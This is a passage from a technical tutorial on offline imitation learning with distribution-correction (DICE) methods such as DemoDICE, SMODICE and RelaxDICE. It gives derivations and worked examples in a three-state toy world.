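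### With expert data alone, matching can reduce to cloning

ValueDICE therefore looks like an offline method that needs no unlabelled data, and Kostrikov and colleagues reported that it beat behavioural cloning offline. Theory gave reason to doubt this advantage. With $m$ expert pairs and $|S|$ states, the worst-case imitation gap of any offline method that has only expert data is at least of order $|S|/((1-\gamma)^2 m)$, up to a cap of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Behavioural cloning already matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined the apparent contradiction.

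Their simplest case sets $\gamma = 0$ and counts every recorded state as a possible start state. With $N$ recorded pairs, and sums written as averages, the objective is

$$\log\frac1N\sum_i e^{\nu(s_i,a_i)} - \frac1N\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_i)}[\nu(s_i,a)].$$

If the policy gives some probability to an action that the expert never took in a recorded state, the value of $\nu$ at that action appears only in the subtracted sum. The minimisation over $\nu$ can then raise this value without limit and drive the objective to minus infinity, so the policy must take only actions recorded in each state. By the KL identity, the objective is minus the divergence between the recorded states paired with the policy's actions and the same states paired with the expert's actions. It reaches its maximum of zero when the policy reproduces the recorded action frequencies, which is the behavioural cloning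 solution.

They could not prove the same result for ValueDICE when $\gamma$ is above zero, but they did prove it for a close relative that minimises the sum of absolute differences between $d^\pi$ and the occupancy estimated from the demonstrations. For this objective, the cloning solution is the only optimum in a task with finitely many states and steps and a single expert trajectory. They expect the conclusion to hold more widely, because an objective computed only on the expert's states does not constrain the policy in other states.

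Their experiments used simulated walking robots and one complete expert trajectory. ValueDICE beat plain cloning, as Kostrikov and colleagues had found, but so did a version of ValueDICE with $\gamma = 0$. The clone performed well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. Adding a small weight decay, which penalises large network parameters, brought it level with ValueDICE. ValueDICE's own code includes a different parameter penalty, and without it ValueDICE performed poorly. Its offline advantage therefore seems to have come from regularisation rather than from matching occupancies.

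Cloning does well from a single trajectory on these robots because their simulator is almost deterministic and every episode starts in nearly the same position, so a clone that copies the trajectory accurately stays on it. Li and colleagues also tested incomplete trajectories, keeping one in every twenty pairs from ten expert trajectories. ValueDICE failed, even though it could run its policy in the environment. DAC, which trains a classifier and then runs reinforcement learning on its output, still worked under the same conditions. Li and colleagues suspect that ValueDICE failed because it lacks a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value function that keeps training from diverging. This test allowed interaction, so it is evidence about how hard ValueDICE is to train, while the evidence that matching reduces to cloning offline comes from the other results.

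To do better than cloning offline, a method needs information about states outside the demonstrations, and the unlabelled data contain it. A variant of ValueDICE mixes a share $\beta$ of other recordings into both the policy's and the expert's distributions, so that $(1-\beta)d^\pi + \beta d^D$ must match $(1-\beta)d^E + \beta d^D$. The expert's policy remains optimal for any $\beta$ below one. Kostrikov and colleagues designed this variant for an agent's own past experience, though the formula could also be applied to unlabelled logs. But training is still a minimax problem over $\pi$ and $\nu$, and it evaluates $\nu$ at actions drawn from $\pi$, which the logs may not contain.

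### Deriving DemoDICE

DemoDICE avoids both problems. Kim and colleagues match the expert's occupancy while penalising distance from the pooled data:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\; -\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^E) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^U) \quad\text{subject to the flow constraint.}$$

The penalty keeps the policy near behaviour whose consequences appear in the data, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The problem is solved for the occupancy $d$ rather than the policy. It is generally not convex in the policy, as Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, which extends DemoDICE to transfer between different robots. In terms of $d$, it has a concave objective and linear constraints.

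**Replace the expert's distribution with a reward.** Write $r(s,a) = \log(d^E/d^U)$, the logarithm of the expert ratio. Since $\log(d/d^E) = \log(d/d^U) - r$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^E) = \mathbb{E}_d[r] - \mathrm{KL}(d\|d^U),$$

and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_d[r] - (1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^U).$$

This is a reinforcement learning problem with a penalty. The reward for a state-action pair is $r = \log[c/(1-c)]$, where $c$ is the output of the previous section's classifier, so pairs more typical of the expert earn more. The penalty still has a coefficient of 1 when $\alpha = 0$. Without the penalty, the best policy would concentrate on the pairs with the highest reward instead of visiting each pair as often as the expert does.

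**Add the multipliers.** Give each state $s$ a number $\nu(s)$ and add $\nu(s)$ times the amount by which the state's inflow exceeds its outflow:

$$\mathbb{E}_d[r] - (1+\alpha)\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^U) + \sum_s\nu(s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\rho_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{x,b}d(x,b)T(s|x,b) - \sum_a d(s,a)\Big].$$

If we minimise this over $\nu$ first, any $d$ that violates the constraint gets a value of minus infinity, because some $\nu(s)$ can grow without limit in the direction that lowers the value. Maximising over $d$ then gives the original problem. Because the objective is concave and the constraints are linear, we can instead maximise over $d$ first and minimise over $\nu$ last, under a mild condition such as the existence of an occupancy that reaches every state.

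**Collect what each pair contributes.** A unit of mass on the pair $(s,a)$ adds to the outflow of $s$, which costs $\nu(s)$, and to the inflow of the states it leads to, which is worth $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$. The expression becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_d[A_\nu] - (1+\alpha)\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^U),$$

$$A_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s).$$

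If we read $\nu(s)$ as the value of state $s$, then $A_\nu$ is an advantage in the reinforcement learning sense, the current reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.

**Substitute the weights.** Putting $d = w\,d^U$ gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[w A_\nu - (1+\alpha)\,w\log w\big].$$

**Solve for the weights.** With $\nu$ fixed, each pair has its own separate term, apart from the requirement that the weights average to one. This requirement changes nothing, because summing the flow constraint over all states already forces the total mass to be one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log w = A_\nu/(1+\alpha)$ plus a constant, so

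$$w_\nu(s,a) = \frac{\exp\big(A_\nu(s,a)/(1+\alpha)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[\exp(A_\nu/(1+\alpha))\big]}.$$

Putting this back leaves a problem in $\nu$ alone:

$$\min_\nu\; L(\nu) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[\nu(s)] + (1+\alpha)\log\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{A_\nu(s,a)}{1+\alpha}\Big)\Big].$$

The advantage is linear in $\nu$, and the logarithm of an average of exponentials of linear functions is convex, so $L$ is convex. A single minimisation over $\nu$ replaces the adversarial optimisation of a policy against a value function. Because $\nu$ depends only on the state, the loss never evaluates actions absent from the data.

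The first term of $L$ pushes down the value of start states. The second pushes up the values of states whose recorded actions have large advantages. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\nu(s)$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\rho_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{x,b}w_\nu(x,b)\,d^U(x,b)\,T(s|x,b) - \sum_a w_\nu(s,a)\,d^U(s,a),$$

which is the inflow of the weighted data into $s$ minus the outflow. At the minimum this is zero in every state, and the weighted data obey the flow constraint.

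**Clone with the weights.** Weighted behavioural cloning with the optimal weights, $w^* = d^*/d^U$, then returns the policy whose occupancy is the solution $d^*$.

The minimum fixes $\nu$ only up to a constant. Adding $C$ to every $\nu(s)$ raises the first term of $L$ by $(1-\gamma)C$ and lowers every advantage by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. An implementation can therefore skip the denominator in $w_\nu$ and weight the pairs by $\exp(A_\nu/(1+\alpha))$. These weights may be off by a common factor, which doesn't affect cloning. When there are finitely many states, Chu and colleagues also prove that gradient descent on $L$ converges, and that the error in the weights shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps. They assume exact averages and a loss that grows at least quadratically with distance from its minimisers.

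### When the flow constraint changes the answer

If the classifier gives the exact expert ratio and $\alpha = 0$, the flow constraint doesn't change the weights, because the expert's occupancy already satisfies it. A constant $\nu$ minimises $L$, the advantage equals $r$ plus a constant, and the weights equal the expert ratio. DemoDICE and ISW-BC therefore give the same policy.

Estimated ratios are another matter. Take the earlier faulty estimate from the three-state world, with 2 on L in place of 3.6 and the other ratios right, for which direct weighting gives L a probability of 0.83. Under the flow constraint, L and G must have equal weights, because the time any policy spends in G depends only on how often it chooses L. DemoDICE with $\alpha = 0$ reconciles the two estimates by averaging their logarithms in proportion to time spent, a tenth on L and nine tenths on G:

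$$2^{0.1}\times 3.6^{0.9} \approx 3.39.$$

The 250 recorded L moves then count as about 849 and the 750 R moves as 100, so the clone picks L with probability 0.895, close to the expert's 0.9.

The averaging can also do harm. Suppose the classifier is right about L but wrongly gives G a ratio of 2. Direct weighting is unaffected, since there is no decision to make in G, and picks L with probability 0.9. DemoDICE carries the error back to the start state, where the ratio for L falls to $3.6^{0.1}\times 2^{0.9} \approx 2.12$ and the probability of L to 0.84. The constraint helps when the classifier's errors are scattered and partly cancel along the way, but a consistent error in states where the agent spends most of its time distorts the decisions that lead there.

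TAILO's discounted sum of scores also passes information backwards, but only along each recorded trajectory. DemoDICE's multipliers pass it back through transitions, so if two trajectories visit the same state, the value learned from what followed that state in one also affects the weights of the actions that led to it in the other.

A positive $\alpha$ is the other reason the constraint matters when the ratios are exact. With a constant $\nu$, the weights are the expert ratio raised to the power $1/(1+\alpha)$, and these need not form an occupancy. Suppose there are two decisions in a row, the pool splits evenly between two actions at each, and the expert always takes the same one. If only the expert's first action leads to the second decision, the ratios of the expert's actions are 2 and 4. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights would be 1.41 and 2. If the pool has mass $m$ at the first decision,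 the weighted flow into the second state is then $0.71\gamma m$, but the flow out is only $0.5\gamma m$. Solving for $\nu$ restores the weights 2 and 4, because the expert's occupancy is the only one that puts no mass on state-action pairs the expert never visits.

When the expert is stochastic, the penalty generally moves the solution itself away from the expert. Yu and colleagues consider this bias too conservative when the unlabelled data are poor. The mixture objective in *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* aims to use the unlabelled data while keeping the original objective of imitating the expert.

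### Expert data without actions

The constraint matters most when the expert data contain no actions. This happens when the demonstrations are videos, or when the expert has a different body from the learner's, so its actions would mean nothing to the learner. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced SMODICE for such data. SMODICE aims to match only the expert's state distribution, by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(d(s)\|d^E(s))$.

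Let $d^O$ be the distribution of the unlabelled data, and assume that it covers every state the expert visits. Inserting $d^O$ into the divergence splits it exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d(s)\|d^E(s)) = \mathbb{E}_d\Big[\log\frac{d^O(s)}{d^E(s)}\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(d(s)\|d^O(s)).$$

The divergence between two distributions over state-action pairs is the divergence between their states plus the average divergence between their action choices, so it is never smaller than the divergence between states alone. Therefore

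$$\mathrm{KL}(d(s)\|d^E(s)) \le \mathbb{E}_d\Big[\log\frac{d^O(s)}{d^E(s)}\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(d(s,a)\|d^O(s,a)).$$

SMODICE minimises the right-hand side, which is looser than the original objective but discourages the policy from choosing actions that are rare in the data. It also gives each state-action pair its own term, which is needed to solve for the weights pair by pair.

Minimising the bound means maximising $\mathbb{E}_d[R(s)] - \mathrm{KL}(d\|d^O)$ under the flow constraint, where the reward is $R(s) = \log(d^E(s)/d^O(s))$. It comes from a classifier trained on states alone, with expert states as positives and unlabelled states as negatives. The best classifier is $c = d^E/(d^E+d^O)$, and its log odds are $R$. (Ma and colleagues print $d^O$ in the numerator, which would reverse the sign of their reward.)

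The rest of the derivation follows DemoDICE, with one generalisation. Ma and colleagues allow any f-divergence that is at least as large as the KL divergence, since the bound then still holds. After the substitution $d = w\,d^O$, each pair contributes $wA_\nu - f(w)$, with $A_\nu = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s)$. The maximum of this over $w$ is, by definition, the conjugate $f^*(A_\nu)$. The problem becomes

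$$\min_\nu\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^O}\big[f^*(A_\nu(s,a))\big],$$

and the weight that achieves the maximum is the slope of the conjugate, $w^* = (f^*)'(A_{\nu^*})$. They train the classifier, then $\nu$, and then the policy, and do not start on the policy until $\nu$ has converged.

| | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | $x\log x$ | $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ |
| Second term of the loss | $\log\mathbb{E}_{d^O}[\exp(A_\nu)]$ | $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{d^O}[(A_\nu+1)^2]$ |
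| Weight | $\exp(A_\nu)$, up to a common factor | $\max(0, A_\nu+1)$ |

The choice between KL and chi-squared matters most for state-action pairs with large advantages. Before the common factor is applied, an advantage of 5 gives a weight of 148 under KL and 6 under chi-squared. Ma and colleagues used KL on three of their walking and running tasks and chi-squared on the others.

Their theorem does not quite cover the chi-squared version. The full chi-squared divergence, $\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2]$, is always at least as large as KL, but their $f$ gives half of it, which can be smaller than KL. For example, if $d^O$ puts 0.9 and 0.1 on two pairs and $d$ puts everything on the first, KL is 0.105 and half of chi-squared is 0.056. The chi-squared objective is still a sensible penalised reward, but it is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the mismatch between states.

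### SMODICE in the three-state world

Suppose the unlabelled data are distributed like the pool in the three-state world, and the expert data list only states. The state ratios are the same as for TAILO, so the reward is $\log 1 = 0$ at the start, $\log 3.6 = 1.28$ in G and $\log 0.133 = -2.01$ in B. If each pair were weighted by its state's ratio, the clone would still pick L a quarter of the time, as the pool does.

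Minimising the KL version of the loss gives $\nu = 0$ at the start, 1.28 in G and $-2.01$ in B, up to a constant. The advantages of the two first moves are

$$A(\text{L}) = 0 + 0.9\times 1.28 - 0 = 1.15, \qquad A(\text{R}) = 0 + 0.9\times(-2.01) - 0 = -1.81.$$

The weights are $e^{1.15} = 3.17$ for L and $e^{-1.81} = 0.163$ for R. The 250 recorded L moves count for 792 and the 750 R moves for 122, so the clone picks L with probability 0.866. In exact form, the odds of L are

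$$\frac{250}{750}\times\Big(\frac{3.6}{0.133}\Big)^{0.9} = \tfrac13\times 27^{0.9} \approx 6.47.$$

The factor of one third reflects that R is more common than L in the pool, and $27^{0.9}$ is G's advantage over B, discounted by one step. The learner never observed an expert action, but it could infer which action to favour from the flow constraint, because a policy can only spend time in G by choosing L first.

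The remaining distance from 0.9 comes from the looseness of the bound. If the policy picks L with probability $p$, the bound equals

$$0.9\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|0.9) + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|0.25),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ compares two choices between L and R. The first part is the mismatch in states that SMODICE sets out to reduce. The second pulls the policy towards the action frequencies in the data, and counts for a tenth because the agent spends a tenth of its time choosing. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it would count for a hundredth, and the clone would pick L with probability 0.897. This pull would be stronger in a task where the agent makes consequential choices at every step.

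The chi-squared version gives L a weight of 3.22 and R a weight of 0.26, and so a probability of 0.806.

### A closed form for chi-squared

With chi-squared and a small number of states, no gradient descent is necessary. The weight $1 + A_\nu$ is linear in $\nu$, and so is the flow constraint, so substituting one into the other gives a linear equation for each state. Let $M$ be the matrix that turns $\nu$ into $\nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$ for every pair, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the probabilities $d^O(s,a)$, and let $R$ list the reward of each pair's state. The weights are $w = 1 + R - M\nu$, and the flow constraint reads $M^\top D w = (1-\gamma)\rho_0$. Solving for $\nu$ gives

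$$\nu^* = (M^\top D M)^{-1}\big[M^\top D(1+R) - (1-\gamma)\rho_0\big].$$

The inverse exists if every state appears in the data. Ma and colleagues estimate $M$ from transition frequencies in the data and prove a bound on the resulting error in $\nu$ that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

Ma and colleagues restrict the multipliers $\nu$ to be non-negative when they set up the problem, but the multiplier of an equality constraint can have either sign. Under KL the restriction is harmless, since we can add any constant to $\nu$. We can't do this under chi-squared, where the solution in the three-state world is $-10.7$ at the start, $-9.4$ in G and $-12.7$ in B. The closed form does not impose the restriction, so it gives this solution.

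The closed form also doesn't clip the weights at zero. If the expert chose L 97% of the time instead of 90%, the closed form would give R a weight of $-0.03$ and L a probability above 1. Setting R's weight to zero afterwards gives the right answer here, because the clone then always picks L. In a larger problem, setting some weights to zero after solving would break the flow constraint elsewhere, and one would have to solve the problem again with $d \ge 0$ enforced.

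### Mismatched experts, examples of success and pairs of states

SMODICE compares only states, so it can copy an expert that moves differently from the learner. In one of Ma and colleagues' grid worlds, the expert can move diagonally, the learner can move only horizontally or vertically, and the unlabelled data come from a random policy. The learner could not match the expert's state occupancy exactly, but SMODICE found the policy that came closest.

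The method can also learn from examples of success, without demonstrations of how to reach it. Ma and colleagues average the probability that a state counts as a success over the policy's occupancy, and show that the logarithm of this average is at least $-\mathrm{KL}(d(s)\|p(s|\text{success}))$ plus a constant. Maximising this lower bound is the same matching problem as before, with the success states in place of the expert's. The implied expert can teleport straight to success. The exact divergence is infinite whenever the learner starts outside the success states, as it normally does, but a fitted classifier avoids this by giving such states a large but finite penalty.

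Ma and colleagues tested this with a point that moves around a square. The unlabelled data contained equally many trajectories to each of the four sides, and the success examples all came from the left side. SMODICE gave much higher weights to the moves along the path to the left. The weights were highest at the start of the path, far from any success state, and fell along it. They interpret this as extra emphasis on the moves where a mistake is most likely to prevent success.

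Matching pairs of successive states uses more of the information in expert data without actions. *LobsDICE* (2022) defines a state-transition occupancy,

$$\bar d^\pi(s,s') = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\, s_{t+1} = s'),$$

the discounted share of time a policy spends moving from $s$ to $s'$, and matches this to the expert's. In the three-state world the step from the start to G is possible only through L, so its ratio is $0.09/0.025 = 3.6$, the same as the state-action ratio for L. An exact match on transitions would recover the expert's 0.9 there without any need to infer the first move from the time spent in G. The advantage disappears where different actions lead to the same next state, since the expert's transitions then give no clue as to which action it took.

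## How strongly to hold the policy to the unlabelled data

DemoDICE penalises distance from the pooled data with strength $\alpha$, and this penalty can pull the solution away from the expert. In the three-state world the size of the shift has an exact formula. A policy there is one number, the probability $p$ of choosing L, and it spends a share $p$ of its whole occupancy on L and G together. Both divergences in the objective therefore compare a single choice:

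$$\min_p\; \mathrm{KL}(p\|0.9) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|0.25).$$

At the minimum, the log odds of L are an average of the expert's log odds and the pool's, with weights 1 and $\alpha$. The expert's odds are 9 and the pool's are one third, so

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \Big(9\times\big(\tfrac13\big)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

The table gives the resulting probability of L for this pool and then for a worse one in which L makes up 1% of first moves.

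| Share of L in the pool | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.05$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.870 | 0.839 | 0.634 |
| 1% | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.829 | 0.744 | 0.232 |

The bias is small at 0.05, the value Kim and colleagues suggest for DemoDICE, but it grows as the logs get worse. Without quality labels, a learner can't determine which row applies to its data.

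The penalty causes no bias when the expert is deterministic and the ratios are exact, but a trained classifier does not output exactly zero for actions the expert never takes. Suppose the expert always picks L, and the classifier gives L the correct ratio of 4 but gives every other action 0.02 instead of 0. DemoDICE then picks L with probability 0.985 at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.825 at $\alpha = 1$.

### What goes wrong at zero

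Setting $\alpha$ to zero is right when the ratios are exact and the data are plentiful, but when the expert's actions are rare in the logs, it gives a few samples nearly all the weight. In the pool with 1% L, a thousand first moves contain ten L moves, and each of them counts 90 times. The effective sample size, which is the number of samples divided by the mean squared weight, is then about 12. At $\alpha = 1$ it is about 168, but the clone picks L less than a quarter of the time.

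Errors in the ratio also harm the policy most at $\alpha = 0$. For example, the earlier pool of 250 L moves and 750 R moves might also contain one recorded move M, a third action that leads to its own absorbing state. The expert never takes M, but the classifier assigns a ratio of 100 to both M and the state after it. At $\alpha = 0$, this one sample has as much weight as all 750 R moves combined, and the policy picks M 9% of the time. Setting $\alpha = 1$ replaces every ratio with its square root, which lowers the probability of M to 1.3%.

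Yu and colleagues warn that with a small $\alpha$ the policy may leave the support of the data, which is the set of state-action pairs that have positive probability under the data. Weighted cloning trains only on recorded pairs, so its policy can leave the support only indirectly, when it has learned from a few heavily weighted samples and has to extrapolate everywhere else. Yu and colleagues also cite theory from offline reinforcement learning in which a smaller $\alpha$ raises the number of samples needed.

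### Charging only for large ratios

Yu and colleagues' method, RelaxDICE, changes the shape of the penalty instead of its strength. It makes the usual coverage assumption, that the target occupancy is at most $B$ times the pooled distribution at every pair. Since the target itself may have ratios up to $B$, the penalty only needs to discourage ratios above $B$, where the data are too thin to support the policy.

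Let $f$ be the convex function of an ordinary f-divergence and let $\beta > 1$ be a bound on the ratio. RelaxDICE replaces $f$ with

$$\tilde f_\beta(w) = \begin{cases} f'(\beta)\,(w-1) & \text{if } w<\beta,\\ f(w) - f(\beta) + f'(\beta)(\beta-1) & \text{if } w\ge\beta.\end{cases}$$

Below $\beta$ this is a straight line through zero at $w = 1$. Since weights average to one over the pooled data, the line contributes nothing on average, and we can subtract it everywhere without changing the total. What remains is zero below $\beta$ and, above it, the height of $f$ over its tangent at $\beta$. For KL, with $f(w) = w\log w$, the penalty becomes

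$$D_{\tilde f_\beta}(d\|d^U) = \mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[w>\beta]\,\big(w\log(w/\beta) - w + \beta\big)\big].$$

A strictly convex function lies above its tangent except at the point of contact. The penalty is therefore zero if no ratio exceeds $\beta$, and positive otherwise.

This gives their Proposition 1. An ordinary f-divergence from the pool is minimised only at the pooled distribution, so it favours the pool over the target whenever the two differ. The relaxed divergence with $\beta = B$ is zero, its minimum, at the target. The proposition covers only the penalty, but if the target is the expert's occupancy, it also minimises $\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^E)$ and so solves the full objective for every $\alpha$. In the three-state world, $\beta = 3.6$ is enough, and the policy picks L with probability 0.9 for every $\alpha$.

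The weights still have a closed form. With the same advantage $A_\nu$ as in DemoDICE,

$$w_\nu = \begin{cases}\exp\!\big(\tfrac{A_\nu}{1+\alpha}-1\big) & \text{if } \tfrac{A_\nu}{1+\alpha} > \log\beta+1,\\[2pt] \exp\!\big(A_\nu - 1 - \alpha(\log\beta+1)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the second case $\alpha$ appears only in a factor shared by all such pairs, so their weights keep the same proportions as without a penalty. In the first case the weight grows more slowly than $u$, the value that the second formula would give. It equals $u^{1/(1+\alpha)}\beta^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, a weighted geometric mean of $u$ and the bound $\beta$. For example, at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3.6$, $u = 100$ gives a weight of about 19.

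The faulty move M shows the benefit. The table gives the probability of each first move, after adjusting the weights to average to one.

| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| DemoDICE, $\alpha=0$ | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| DemoDICE, $\alpha=1$ | 0.626 | 0.361 | 0.013 |
| RelaxDICE, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=3.6$ | 0.883 | 0.098 | 0.019 |

RelaxDICE suppresses the bad sample nearly as well as DemoDICE does at $\alpha=1$, and barely disturbs the choice between L and R.

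This depends on knowing $\beta$, but the true bound is unknown for the same reason the ratio is. Yu and colleagues set $\beta$ automatically, for example to a running average of the largest estimated ratio in each minibatch. An overestimated ratio then raises the bound meant to limit it. With minibatches of 256 from the 1,001 moves, 23% of batches would contain M, the running average would settle near 25, and M's probability would rise to about 5%. Rare errors raise the bound less than common ones, so the rule gives partial protection.

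The second version, RelaxDICE-DRC, measures the penalty from $\hat r\,d^U$, the pooled data multiplied by the estimated ratio. This distribution should be closer to the expert's, so a bound of 1.5 or 2 may be enough. However, errors in $\hat r$ now affect both the penalty and the reward. For the move M, the penalty would begin only at a weight of 150 or more. The faulty weight is 100, so the result would be the same as with no penalty.

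Yu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 in tests on two simulated robots, each with four mixtures of expert and random data. DemoDICE's performance dropped significantly as $\alpha$ rose, whereas RelaxDICE's was roughly flat in all eight settings. The argument predicts this difference, which matters in practice because tuning $\alpha$ usually means running candidate policies in the environment.

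A stricter method drops the penalty and forbids some state-action pairs. DexDICE, by Seo and colleagues, uses one set of demonstrations from a safe expert and another from a high-performing expert. It matches the high-performing expert's occupancy using only pairs that the safe expert's distribution covers.

### Mixing the logs into both sides

RelaxDICE still assumes that the pool covers the target. ReDICE, the method in *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset*, removes this assumption by building its objective from mixture distributions. A general form of such an objective, which *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* sets out in its review of earlier methods, works like ValueDICE's mixture variant. It mixes the same share $\lambda$ of the unlabelled distribution $d^O$ into the learner's occupancy and the expert's:

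$$\min_d\; \mathrm{KL}(m\|t), \qquad m = (1-\lambda)\,d + \lambda\, d^O, \qquad t = (1-\lambda)\,d^E + \lambda\, d^O.$$

The expert's occupancy is again the optimum, so the unlabelled data cause no bias and $\lambda$ doesn't need to be small. Coverage is not a problem either, because the target $t$ contains the expert's distribution by construction and so is positive wherever the expert goes, even where the logs have no data.

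A large $\lambda$ weakens the signal. In the three-state world, a policy that imitates the pool has $p = 0.25$, and its divergence from the expert is 1.19 without mixing, 0.22 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.010 with $\lambda = 0.9$. The expert is still optimal, but with $\lambda = 0.9$ a small sampling error can hide the difference between the expert and the pool.

ReDICE's dual problem is a Gumbel regression. The KL objective above shows how a regression of this kind can arise. Write $\delta_\nu(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s)$, and add the multipliers as for DemoDICE. Since $d = (m - \lambda d^O)/(1-\lambda)$, an average over $d$ is a difference between averages over $m$ and over the logs. Maximising over $m$ then gives

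$$\min_\nu\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[\nu(s)] - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^O}[\delta_\nu] + \log\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\delta_\nu}{1-\lambda}\Big)\Big].$$

This ignores the requirement that $m$ be at least $\lambda d^O$, but the solution $m = t$ satisfies it anyway. Every average is over recorded data. No classifier is needed, because the expert enters through samples from $t$ rather than through a ratio.

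The last term is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. For any quantity $x$, this logarithm is the value of a simpler minimisation over a number $V$:

$$\log\mathbb{E}[e^x] = \min_V\;\mathbb{E}[e^{x-V}] + V - 1.$$

Fitting $V$ this way is called Gumbel regression. It amounts to assuming that the errors in $x$ follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) explains that, in reinforcement learning, if the estimated value of each action has Gumbel noise of scale $b$, the highest estimate has expected value $b\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/b)$, where $Q$ is the average estimate. The regression replaces the logarithm of an average with plain averages, which are easier to estimate from minibatches.

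A mixture objective also needs its own way of extracting the policy. With exact data, the solution of the problem above is $m = t$, so every weight $m/t$ equals one. Cloning with these weights would copy the mixture, mistakes included. To recover the expert, one has to take the logs' share back out,

$$\frac{d}{t} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(\frac{m}{t} - \lambda\,\frac{d^O}{t}\Big),$$

and this brings back a ratio to estimate, although one that cannot exceed $1/\lambda$. A small error can make the difference negative. ReDICE has a new extraction step, which its summary describes as helping the agent focus on useful actions.

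### Measuring distance between states

KL and the other f-divergences compare two distributions pair by pair, so a state just beside the expert's path is as wrong as one on the far side of the room. The Wasserstein distance instead measures the least total cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other, given a cost $c(s,s')$ for moving a unit between two states. It stays finite even when the distributions share no states. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that learn a critic function, which solves the dual form of this problem, from methods that work with the transport plan itself. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, took the second route because the usual dual form in practice restricts the cost to Euclidean distance, and they found that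 the choice of cost strongly affects performance. Their method, PW-DICE, minimises

$$\sum_{s,s'}\Pi(s,s')\,c(s,s') + \epsilon_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\|U) + \epsilon_2\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^O)$$

under the flow constraint. The plan $\Pi$ moves the learner's state occupancy onto the expert's, and $U$ is the product of the expert's and the logs' state distributions. The cost includes a learned part that is small when one state can reach another along the recorded trajectories. SMODICE is the special case with $\epsilon_1\to0$, $\epsilon_2 = 1$ and a cost of minus SMODICE's reward, which depends only on the learner's state.

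The last term again pulls the policy towards the logs, but under a Wasserstein distance, unlike under KL, a weak pull can have no effect. In the three-state world, let $c$ be the cost of moving between G and B. With $\epsilon_1 = 0$, the transport cost is $0.9\,c\,|p-0.9|$, which has a sharp corner at the expert's probability. If $\epsilon_2$ is below about $0.27c$, the solution stays at the corner and the policy picks L with probability exactly 0.9. At $\epsilon_2 = c$, the probability is 0.45. A positive $\epsilon_1$, which PW-DICE needs to make the dual problem easy to optimise, rounds off the corner and brings back some of the bias.

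### Moving away from bad behaviour

Sometimes part of the recorded data does have a label, and the label is "bad", as with records from cars that crashed. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* uses such data in its own DICE method, ContraDICE. If $d^G$ is the distribution of the good demonstrations and $d^B$ that of the bad ones, the objective is

$$\min_d\;\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^G) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^B),$$

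where $\alpha$ is now the strength of the push away from the bad data. Subtracting a convex function usually destroys convexity, and the dual derivation depends on convexity. Here it survives because both divergences contain the same curved term. Expanding them gives

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d\log d \;-\; \sum_{s,a} d\,\big(\log d^G - \alpha\log d^B\big).$$

The second sum is linear in $d$, and $d\log d$ is convex, so the expression is convex as long as $\alpha\le1$. The cancellation relies on the logarithm, and other f-divergences may not produce it.

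Adding and subtracting $\log d^U$ turns the objective into

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^U) - \mathbb{E}_d[\Psi], \qquad \Psi = \log\frac{d^G}{d^U} - \alpha\log\frac{d^B}{d^U},$$

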